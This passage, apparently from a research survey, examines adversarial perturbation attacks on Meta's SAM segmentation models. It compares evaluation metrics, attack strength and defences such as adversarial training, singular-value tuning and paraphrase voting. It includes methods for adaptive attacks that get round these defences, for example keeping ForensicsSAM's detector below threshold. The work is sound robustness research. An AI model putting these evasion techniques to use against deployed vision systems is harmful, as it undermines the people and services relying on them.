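- The attacker must choose the training prompts. For UCD, changing only these prompts moved average AP between 18.7% and 46.0%.
- One of UAP-SAM2's losses compares consecutive video frames. Wang and colleagues trained on separate photographs, so they had to drop this loss or apply it to unrelated images.

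Both teams describe their adaptations only briefly, mainly saying that all the attacks used the same optimisation settings. Readers therefore cannot estimate how much these choices contributed.

The test data probably matter less. Zhou and colleagues used SA-Co for both training and the phrase tests and don't say whether the videos were separate, while Wang and colleagues say they used separate images. But UAP-SAM2 also reduced mIoU to below 5% for click prompts on frames from three other datasets, so familiar data can't be the main reason for its success.

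To separate these causes, the teams could exchange their UAP-SAM2 patterns. If Wang and colleagues' pattern also left most masks intact in the other team's evaluation, the difference would come from how the teams computed the patterns. If it removed nearly all of the masks, the difference would come from the metric or test data.

Until then, the successful result is better evidence about SAM 3's vulnerability because, if the measurement is correct, it shows that such a pattern exists. The weak result shows only that one attempt didn't find it. UCD's 38-point lead over UAP-SAM2 in average AP is therefore poor evidence that UCD is a much better method. Its lead over GRAT is only 3 points, 18.7% against 21.8%.

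### When AP and mIoU disagree

AP and mIoU can lead to opposite conclusions about the same masks. Suppose a test set contains ten photographs, each with one object of 1,000 pixels. Without an attack, the model returns 900 pixels of each object and nothing else, so every mask has an IoU of 90%. The masks meet nine of AP's ten IoU thresholds, which run from 50% to 95%, so AP is also 90%.

The table shows three possible attacks. The last two columns give the share of photographs on which each attack succeeds, first if success means an IoU below 50%, then if it means an IoU below 30%.

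| Effect of the attack | AP | mIoU | Success below 50% | Success below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every mask's IoU falls to 45% | 0% | 45% | 100% | 0% |
| Five masks disappear, five stay the same | 45% | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Every photograph gains a large false mask | 90% | 9% | 100% | 100% |

An attack that lowers every mask's IoU to 45% leaves no mask that meets even the lowest AP threshold, although each still covers part of its object. If five masks disappear instead, mIoU is the same but AP is much higher.

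In the last row, the model keeps the original masks and adds a false mask of 9,000 background pixels to each photograph. AP doesn't change if all the false masks score lower than the correct ones, because the evaluator matches every object before it reaches the false masks. But if the evaluator merges the masks in each photograph before computing IoU, only 900 of the 10,000 pixels in the union are correct.

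False masks could therefore produce a high AP and a very low mIoU, as in the two UAP-SAM2 results, but they would also lower cgF1, which counts false masks with scores above 0.5. In the test by Wang and colleagues, UAP-SAM2 lowered cgF1 on SACo-Gold from 56.4 to 49.2, a 13% loss, the same as for AP. The attack evidently left most of the correct masks intact and added few confident false ones, so switching the metric to mIoU would probably not bring the score close to zero.

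The success rates in the table also depend on an arbitrary threshold. An attack that lowers every mask's IoU to 45% always succeeds if the IoU must fall below 50%, but never succeeds if it must fall below 30%. An attack that removes half the masks and leaves the rest intact succeeds half the time under either threshold. Long and colleagues require an IoU below 50% for both a click and a box, while Chen and colleagues require the mask's area to be less than 30% of the object's, so their success rates can't be compared directly, even at the same budget. If papers published the distribution of IoU for all test masks, readers could calculate the success rate at any IoU threshold.

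The perturbation budget can also change which model looks more robust. In *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) looked for the smallest perturbation that made a model mislabel 99% of an image's pixels. One model required larger perturbations on most images, but another was more robust to perturbations below 0.015 (about 4/255), which they consider practically invisible.

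Even mIoU has more than one definition. Suppose one photograph contains a bird of 9,000 pixels and another a bird of 1,000. An attack erases the smaller bird's mask and leaves the larger one's intact. Pooling all the pixels gives an IoU of 90%, while averaging the two photographs gives 50%. Halmosi and colleagues found a similar gap in a model with fixed categories, which was more robust on large objects than on small ones. Under attack, its mIoU was 32.8% when they pooled pixels within each category and 13.2% when they averaged over images.

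In the AdvPCS paper, Zhou and colleagues define mIoU as an average over categories, although SAM 3's phrases don't form a fixed list of categories. Their definition also doesn't specify how to combine several masks for one phrase. Anyone trying to reproduce their scores would need both details.

### Models that looked robust until researchers tried harder

Research on models with fixed categories shows that a weak attack can make a model seem more robust than it is. Several teams trained such models on attacked images and reported that the models had become robust. Halmosi and Jelasity retested two of them, DDC-AT and PGD-AT-50, and also tested PGD-AT-100, which they trained themselves. The number in each PGD-AT name is the percentage of training images that were attacked.

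They increased the number of PGD steps and added two attacks. CIRA pushes the features from the model's main image network in a random direction. CIRA+ also raises the cross-entropy of the final prediction. The table shows mIoU on street scenes at a budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255.

| Model | No attack | PGD, 6 steps | PGD, 120 steps | CIRA, 120 steps | CIRA+, 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
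| DDC-AT | 71.7% | 28.7% | 14.3% | 10.9% | 0.5% |
| PGD-AT-50 | 69.0% | 25.8% | 14.7% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| PGD-AT-100 | 42.5% | 19.0% | 11.3% | 35.1% | 13.8% |

Under a six-step PGD attack, DDC-AT looks like the most robust model. More PGD steps halve its score, and CIRA+ reduces it almost to zero. But CIRA+ isn't the strongest attack on every model. PGD lowers PGD-AT-100's mIoU more than CIRA+ does in the same number of steps, and CIRA alone does little damage to that model.

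Halmosi and colleagues later combined ten attacks and kept the most damaging result for each image. A version of DDC-AT with a different architecture scored between 0.6% and 45.3% under single attacks, and 0.02% under the combination. The highest score came from DAG, an attack that repeatedly targets the pixels the model still labels correctly. When they increased DAG's step size from 0.001 to 0.003, the score fell to 20.8%. A poorly chosen step size can therefore more than double a model's score under the same attack.

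Croce and colleagues built their own combination, SEA, from three losses:

- Masked cross-entropy ignores pixels that are already wrong.
- Balanced masked cross-entropy also gives more weight to pixels from rare categories, because mIoU counts every category equally.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. Unlike cross-entropy, it has an upper limit, and a pixel's influence shrinks towards zero as the prediction becomes completely wrong.

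If the correct label has a probability of 1% at one pixel and 50% at another, cross-entropy gives the first pixel twice the influence of the second. Jensen-Shannon divergence instead gives the second pixel about six times the influence of the first.

Jensen-Shannon divergence tends to work better at small budgets, where many pixels are close to changing their label and could easily change back. Masked cross-entropy tends to work better at large budgets because most pixels are already firmly wrong and the attacker can concentrate on the rest. SEA runs each loss for 300 steps and keeps whichever result is worst for the model.

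### What a sound test needs

A baseline attack needs settings that suit it for the comparison to be fair. Both SAM 3 teams used the same learning rate and number of updates for every attack, which can favour the attack they chose those settings for. Croce and colleagues instead searched for suitable step sizes for the two older attacks they compared with SEA, and gave every attack 300 steps. They also kept the image with the highest loss from each baseline run, in case the last step wasn't the best.

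Reproducing an earlier result would catch mistakes in a baseline's code. On the original SAM, Zhou and colleagues found that DarkSAM lowered mIoU for clicks on SA-1B from 77.2% to 0.1%. If a new implementation can't come close to that, its weakness on SAM 3 is not evidence that SAM 3 resists the attack. It would also help to compare the attack with random noise of the same size. In the UCD experiments, average AP was 59.5% under DarkSAM and 59.4% without an attack, so there is no sign that the optimised pattern did more harm than noise would.

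Researchers should use separate prompts to compute an attack, choose its settings and test it. They should also test universal attacks on new images. Separate scores for new wordings, new objects and new images would show which of these an attack transfers to.

Repeating an attack with several random seeds would show whether a small lead is reliable. Wang and colleagues selected test images three times but report only averages, which don't show how much the result varies when they compute the pattern again. Zhou and colleagues tried three more seeds for AdvPCS and found little variation, but they didn't report the same test for the baselines. UCD's lead over GRAT on LVIS is 1.3 AP points, 30.5% against 31.8%, with 100 test images per sample. Without a measure of variation, we can't tell whether that difference is due to chance.

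Plotting the loss and test score during training would show whether an attack had enough updates. SEA became much stronger between 50 and 300 steps, but continuing to 500 lowered the scores by only about another 0.1 points. For UAP-SAM2 on SAM 3, similar curves could show whether the attack was still improving when Wang and colleagues stopped after 200 updates. Even if the curves are flat, a different learning rate or loss might lower the score further, so researchers should try those too.

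SEA combines several losses and can choose the most damaging perturbation for each image. Doing the same with universal attacks would overstate what a single pattern can do, because a universal attacker has to use one pattern for all images. Researchers could instead compute one pattern against SAM 3's candidate scores, another against its masks and a third against its encoder features, then choose the strongest using images outside the test set.

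## Which defences have been tried, and do they hold?

Developers can train a model to withstand attacks, or leave its weights unchanged and change how its input or output is processed. The low-compute defences tried on SAM 3 either leave the attack almost as strong or make the model's masks much worse on unattacked images. Tuning the end of SAM's encoder has worked better, but the reported gains were measured against perturbations computed before the tuning.

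### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway:

minimise over θ: average over images x of [ max over r of L( f(x + r; θ), y ) ], subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y is the correct mask, and L measures the model's error. PGD solves the inner part approximately, and ordinary training handles the outer part. The developer has to repeat the attack throughout training because the worst perturbation may change as the weights change.

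Adversarial training takes much more computation than normal training because each PGD step takes about as much as a normal training step. Croce and colleagues point out that an attack of k steps multiplies the computation by k + 1, so five steps multiply it by six. This matters more for a model with an image encoder as large as SAM's. The developer of a promptable model must also decide which prompts to use in the inner attack, a choice that doesn't arise with fixed-category models.

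Croce and colleagues reduced the training compute for fixed-category models by starting from an image classifier that was already robust. The table shows mIoU for one architecture on the VOC dataset under SEA, their combination of three attacks. An epoch is one pass over the training images. The relative compute figures follow from the k + 1 rule and exclude the classifier's training.

| Starting classifier | Attack steps | Epochs | Relative cost | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
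|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 1 | 77.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 1 | 75.9% | 60.8% | 21.0% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 6 | 76.3% | 59.6% | 16.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 2 | 73.1% | 59.0% | 28.2% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 2 | 75.2% | 64.9% | 34.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 12 | 75.5% | 64.8% | 35.1% |

After 50 epochs of training with two attack steps, the model that started from an ordinary classifier has no robustness, while the one that started from a robust classifier keeps most of its score at 4/255. Training from the ordinary classifier takes six times as long to reach a similar result.

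The robust models lose only a few points on clean images, but they are far from secure at 8/255, the usual perturbation budget in work on SAM. On ADE20K, which has many more categories, the same method gave an mIoU of 31.7% without an attack, 17.2% at 4/255 and 4.9% at 8/255. Croce and colleagues trained for a budget of 4/255. Training for a larger budget might help at 8/255, but would probably reduce clean accuracy somewhat.

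SAM's developers could use the same method by retraining SAM from a robust encoder, but that would be a major undertaking. Most outside researchers can only adjust the released weights.

### Tuning 512 numbers in SAM

Full adversarial training takes a lot of computation and can make a large model forget what it learned before. To avoid both problems, Long and colleagues tune only 512 parameters, all in the convolutional layers at the end of SAM's encoder.

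To find these numbers, they use singular value decomposition, which writes a layer's weight matrix as a product of three matrices:

W = U · P · Vᵀ

The columns of V are patterns that the layer responds to, and the columns of U are the patterns it produces. P is diagonal, and its entries, the singular values, determine how strongly the layer passes on each pattern. Long and colleagues freeze U and V and train only P. Suppose a perturbation mainly excites a pattern with a singular value of 4, while the object depends on another with a singular value of 2. Training can lower the 4 to 1 and leave the 2 unchanged. But if the perturbation and the object excite the same pattern, changing its singular value affects both.

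One defence is to train the model on attacked images. Researchers did this for 500 epochs with images from VOC, using a loss that rewards positive logits on the annotated object. They measured mIoU on clean images and under their own shared-feature attack, which they had designed to defeat click and box prompts together, with a budget of 16/255.

| Dataset | Clean click: original | Clean click: tuned | Clean box: original | Clean box: tuned | Attacked: original | Attacked: tuned |
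|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 53.5% | 71.3% | 87.1% | 80.9% | 6.4% | 35.0% |
| COCO | 38.1% | 54.8% | 78.8% | 64.2% | 5.9% | 29.6% |
| SA-1B | 32.0% | 28.7% | 94.0% | 74.0% | 8.1% | 36.0% |

Tuning raises mIoU under this attack by 24 to 29 points on these datasets, and by similar amounts under attacks computed for a click or a box alone. But it lowers the score for box prompts on unattacked images by 6 points on VOC, 15 on COCO and 20 on SA-1B, the dataset Meta used to train SAM.

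With click prompts, scores on clean images rise by about 17 points on VOC and COCO, probably because the tuned model learned from VOC's annotations to outline whole objects. It therefore returns fewer masks of a part when the annotator wanted the whole. Some of the gain under attack could have the same cause, but not all of it, because that gain is just as large on SA-1B, where the clean click score fell.

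Long and colleagues also tuned SAM in other ways on the same attacked images. LoRA, with 144,000 trainable parameters, gave slightly better results than tuning the singular values against two of the three attacks on SA-1B, but lowered the clean box score there to 58.0%. Tuning nearly all the parameters lowered it to 8.6%. Long and colleagues conclude that the choice of parameters matters more than their number. The low score from full tuning probably also reflects the small training set, which had at most about 1,400 images, so it is weak evidence of what full adversarial training on SA-1B would do.

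This method takes little compute partly because it skips the inner part of the min-max problem. Long and colleagues computed the attacked images in advance and didn't describe recomputing them as the weights changed. They also tested the tuned model on precomputed attacked images, so their results show that it resists perturbations computed for other weights, as in a transfer attack. An attacker who has the tuned weights could look for a perturbation that activates the patterns the new singular values still pass on.

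### Correcting the features only when needed

*ForensicsSAM* (Peng, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is built on SAM and finds manipulated regions in photographs. To avoid losing performance on clean images, it changes the encoder only when it detects a likely attack. A small separate network estimates the probability that an image contains an adversarial perturbation. If this exceeds 0.5, the model switches on extra LoRA weights in parts of the encoder.

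Peng and colleagues train these weights on pairs of clean and attacked images. The loss penalises differences between the two images' features at five points in the encoder, including its final output. This can correct a distortion before it passes through the whole encoder, whereas the tuned singular values act only at the end.

The adapted SAM model reportedly resists attacks better than earlier forgery detectors. It is designed to withstand an attacker who computes perturbations on the original SAM without access to the adapted model's weights. An attacker who also had the detector's weights could add a loss term that keeps the detector's estimate below 0.5. The extra weights would then stay off, and the encoder would process the image without correction.

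*LORE* (2025) describes another way to protect performance on clean images, which is to train a visual encoder on attacked images while keeping its features for clean images close to the original ones. The method is unsupervised, so applying it to SAM's encoder might not require prompts or annotated masks. Developers could also keep using SAM's existing mask decoder, because the clean features would barely change.

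Some "robust" versions of SAM are designed for degraded images rather than adversarial attacks. *GaRA-SAM* (Lee, Gwon and colleagues, 2025) is one example, and *RobustMedSAM* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses noise, blur and motion artefacts in medical scans. Success on degraded images is weak evidence of adversarial robustness, because the original SAM already handles random noise fairly well but still loses almost every mask under PGD.

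### Asking SAM 3 the same thing four ways

Wang and colleagues tested three defences against UCD, their universal attack on SAM 3. One is voting over paraphrases. For the phrase "striped cat", they also prompt the model with "a photo of striped cat", "all striped cat" and "the visible striped cat". They match the masks from the four prompts and keep a mask only if its average score exceeds 0.5.

| | Mask AP: clean | Mask AP: attacked | Loss | cgF1: clean | cgF1: attacked | Loss |
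|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.43% | 18.73% | 68% | 50.32 | 20.49 | 59% |
| Voting | 16.55% | 2.03% | 88% | 12.81 | 4.53 | 65% |

With voting, SAM 3 scores lower on clean images than it does under attack without voting. The attack removes 15 AP points with voting, compared with 41 without it, but only because the clean score is already so low. Those 15 points are a larger share of the clean score than the 41 points lost without voting.

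Wang and colleagues don't explain why voting hurts performance so much. The averaging rule may be too strict. If a correct mask scores 0.9 for "striped cat" but 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the other wordings, its average is 0.475 and it is dropped. The longer wordings may also work less well with a model designed for short noun phrases.

Using paraphrases doesn't have to hurt clean performance. In *Calibrating Promptable Concept Segmentation via Paraphrase Consistency*, Shykula, Kohut and colleagues check only detections with scores between 0.2 and 0.6, and keep one if the model finds the same region with at least one paraphrase of the prompt. On SA-Co Gold, this removed 35% of SAM 3's false positives and raised F1 by 2.1 points. They wanted to make the model's confidence more reliable, and their procedure mainly removes false masks. UCD poses a different problem because it makes correct masks disappear.

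Even with a better voting rule, all four prompts would use the same distorted image features. Wang and colleagues also computed UCD with up to four phrases per image, so it depends less on any single wording.

### Retraining only SAM 3's head

Their second defence freezes the image and text encoders and retrains the head, the part of the detector that produces masks and scores. The training data mix clean images with images that contain the UCD pattern. They then tested the retrained head with the original pattern and with a pattern recomputed against that head.

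| Model | Attack | Mask AP | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 59.43% | 50.32 |
| Original | Original UCD pattern | 18.73% | 20.49 |
| Retrained head | None | 60.62% | 48.90 |
| Retrained head | Original UCD pattern | 20.84% | 17.21 |
| Retrained head | Recomputed pattern | 32.28% | 22.71 |

The new head preserves performance on clean images but hardly helps against the attack, even though it was trained on UCD-perturbed images, which favoured the defence. AP under the original pattern rises by 2 points, while cgF1 falls by 3.

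The defended model's AP against an attacker who has its weights is at most 20.84%, because that attacker could still use the original pattern, and a better attack could lower it further. The 32.28% is therefore not evidence that the defence works against an informed attacker.

An adaptive attack should do at least as well as the fixed one, since it can use any pattern the fixed attack can. If it does worse, the optimisation has missed a pattern known to exist. UCD uses only 200 updates and large steps, and the settings that worked on the original head may not suit the new one. Starting from the fixed attack's pattern and keeping the strongest version found would prevent this failure.

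### Filtering unstable masks in video

Wang and colleagues' third defence removes erratic masks from a video. It keeps a mask only if the median of its recent scores is high enough and the mask overlaps enough with the last accepted one. They tested it on the clean frames that follow a few attacked ones.

| Attacked frames | No filter: clean video | No filter: after attack | Filter: clean video | Filter: after attack |
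|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.45% | 43.45% | 31.44% | 28.90% |
| 7 | 48.26% | 42.95% | 31.41% | 30.86% |
| 14 | 53.94% | 43.58% | 38.32% | 37.21% |

The attack lowers AP by at most 3 points with the filter, compared with 4 to 10 points without it. But the filter lowers AP by about 16 points on clean videos. In all three settings, a user would get better masks from the attacked video without the filter than from the clean video with it.

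The filter can't restore an object that the attack has hidden, because it only removes masks. It may also discard correct masks of fast-moving objects. For example, if a square object 100 pixels wide moves 40 pixels sideways between frames, its two correct masks have an IoU of only 43%.

### Corrupting the image or pruning the model

In the AdvPCS paper, Zhou and colleagues tested two other defences on SAM 3 and SAM 3.1. They first corrupted the images with simulated spatter or changes in colour saturation to try to disrupt the perturbation. At the highest severity, mIoU on clean SA-Co images fell from about 70% to 40%, while mIoU on attacked images stayed below 15% throughout.

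They also pruned the models, removing some of their parameters. Removing 60% lowered mIoU on clean DAVIS data from about 70% to less than 5%, while mIoU under attack stayed close to zero. Zhou and colleagues had found the same pattern with UAP-SAM2 on SAM 2, where pruning and image corruption both lowered mIoU on clean data but barely changed it under attack.

These tests rule out two crude defences, spatter and saturation, but both were unlikely candidates. Neither is designed to remove faint noise, and spatter also hides parts of the picture. Denoising or compression would be a more natural choice. Croce and colleagues are sceptical of denoising too, because the researchers who proposed it for older segmentation models tested it only against limited attacks, and stronger tests broke similar defences for image classifiers.

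### Why the encoder is the better place for a defence

SAM's mask decoder never receives the image x itself, only the encoder's features φ(x) and the prompt.

Retraining the decoder can't recover information that the encoder has lost. If the encoder gives an attacked photograph of a dog exactly the same features as a photograph of an empty lawn, any given prompt will produce the same mask for both, whatever the decoder's weights. Real attacks rarely go that far, so a retrained decoder may be able to use whatever information survives.

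*Segment (Almost) Nothing* exploits this dependence by distorting the embedding without using a prompt. In UCD, too, removing the part that distorts the features weakened the attack more than removing any other part. SAM 3's retrained head therefore had to work with features the attack was designed to spoil.

An encoder defence would instead keep the features φ(x + r) close to φ(x) for every perturbation within the budget. The decoder would then receive nearly the same features as it does for the clean image, so the defence would help whether the prompt is a click, a box or a phrase. It could also help protect models that other developers build on the encoder. Qin and colleagues describe SAM's encoder as a single point of risk for such models and call for more robust foundation models.

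The experiments so far support this argument without proving it. Tuning the end of SAM's encoder recovered over 20 points of mIoU, and retraining SAM 3's head recovered 2 points of AP, but the two experiments used different models, attacks and metrics. Wang and colleagues describe their head tuning as lightweight, so longer training might recover more. A direct comparison would tune the encoder and the head of the same model separately, using the same data and amount of computation, and then recompute the attack against each.

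### Which defences have faced an adaptive attack?

Few of these defences have been tested against adaptive attacks, which are the fairest test because the models' weights are public.

| Defence | Where it acts | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding crops separately (SAM) | Input | Yes, and the attack succeeded |
| Retrained head (SAM 3) | After the encoder | Yes, but weaker than the fixed attack |
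| Tuned singular values (SAM) | End of the encoder | None described |
| Paraphrase voting (SAM 3) | Prompt and output | No result reported |
| Temporal filter (SAM 3) | Output | No result reported |
| Image corruption (SAM 2, SAM 3) | Input | None described |
| Pruning (SAM 2, SAM 3) | Model weights | None described |

Encoding crops separately, a setting for finer detail, recovered some objects until Croce and Hein included crops in their optimisation.

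Tuning the singular values is the most promising of the defences that have not had such a test. To test it, an attacker would need to rerun the shared-feature attack and a plain encoder attack on the tuned weights, preferably at 8/255 as well as 16/255.

Most of the other adaptive attacks would be easy to build. Against paraphrase voting, the attacker could average the loss over all four wordings. Against image corruption, they could apply random spatter at each step and average the gradients, and against pruning they could compute the pattern on the pruned model. These attacks matter less because the defences already make the masks on clean images unusable.
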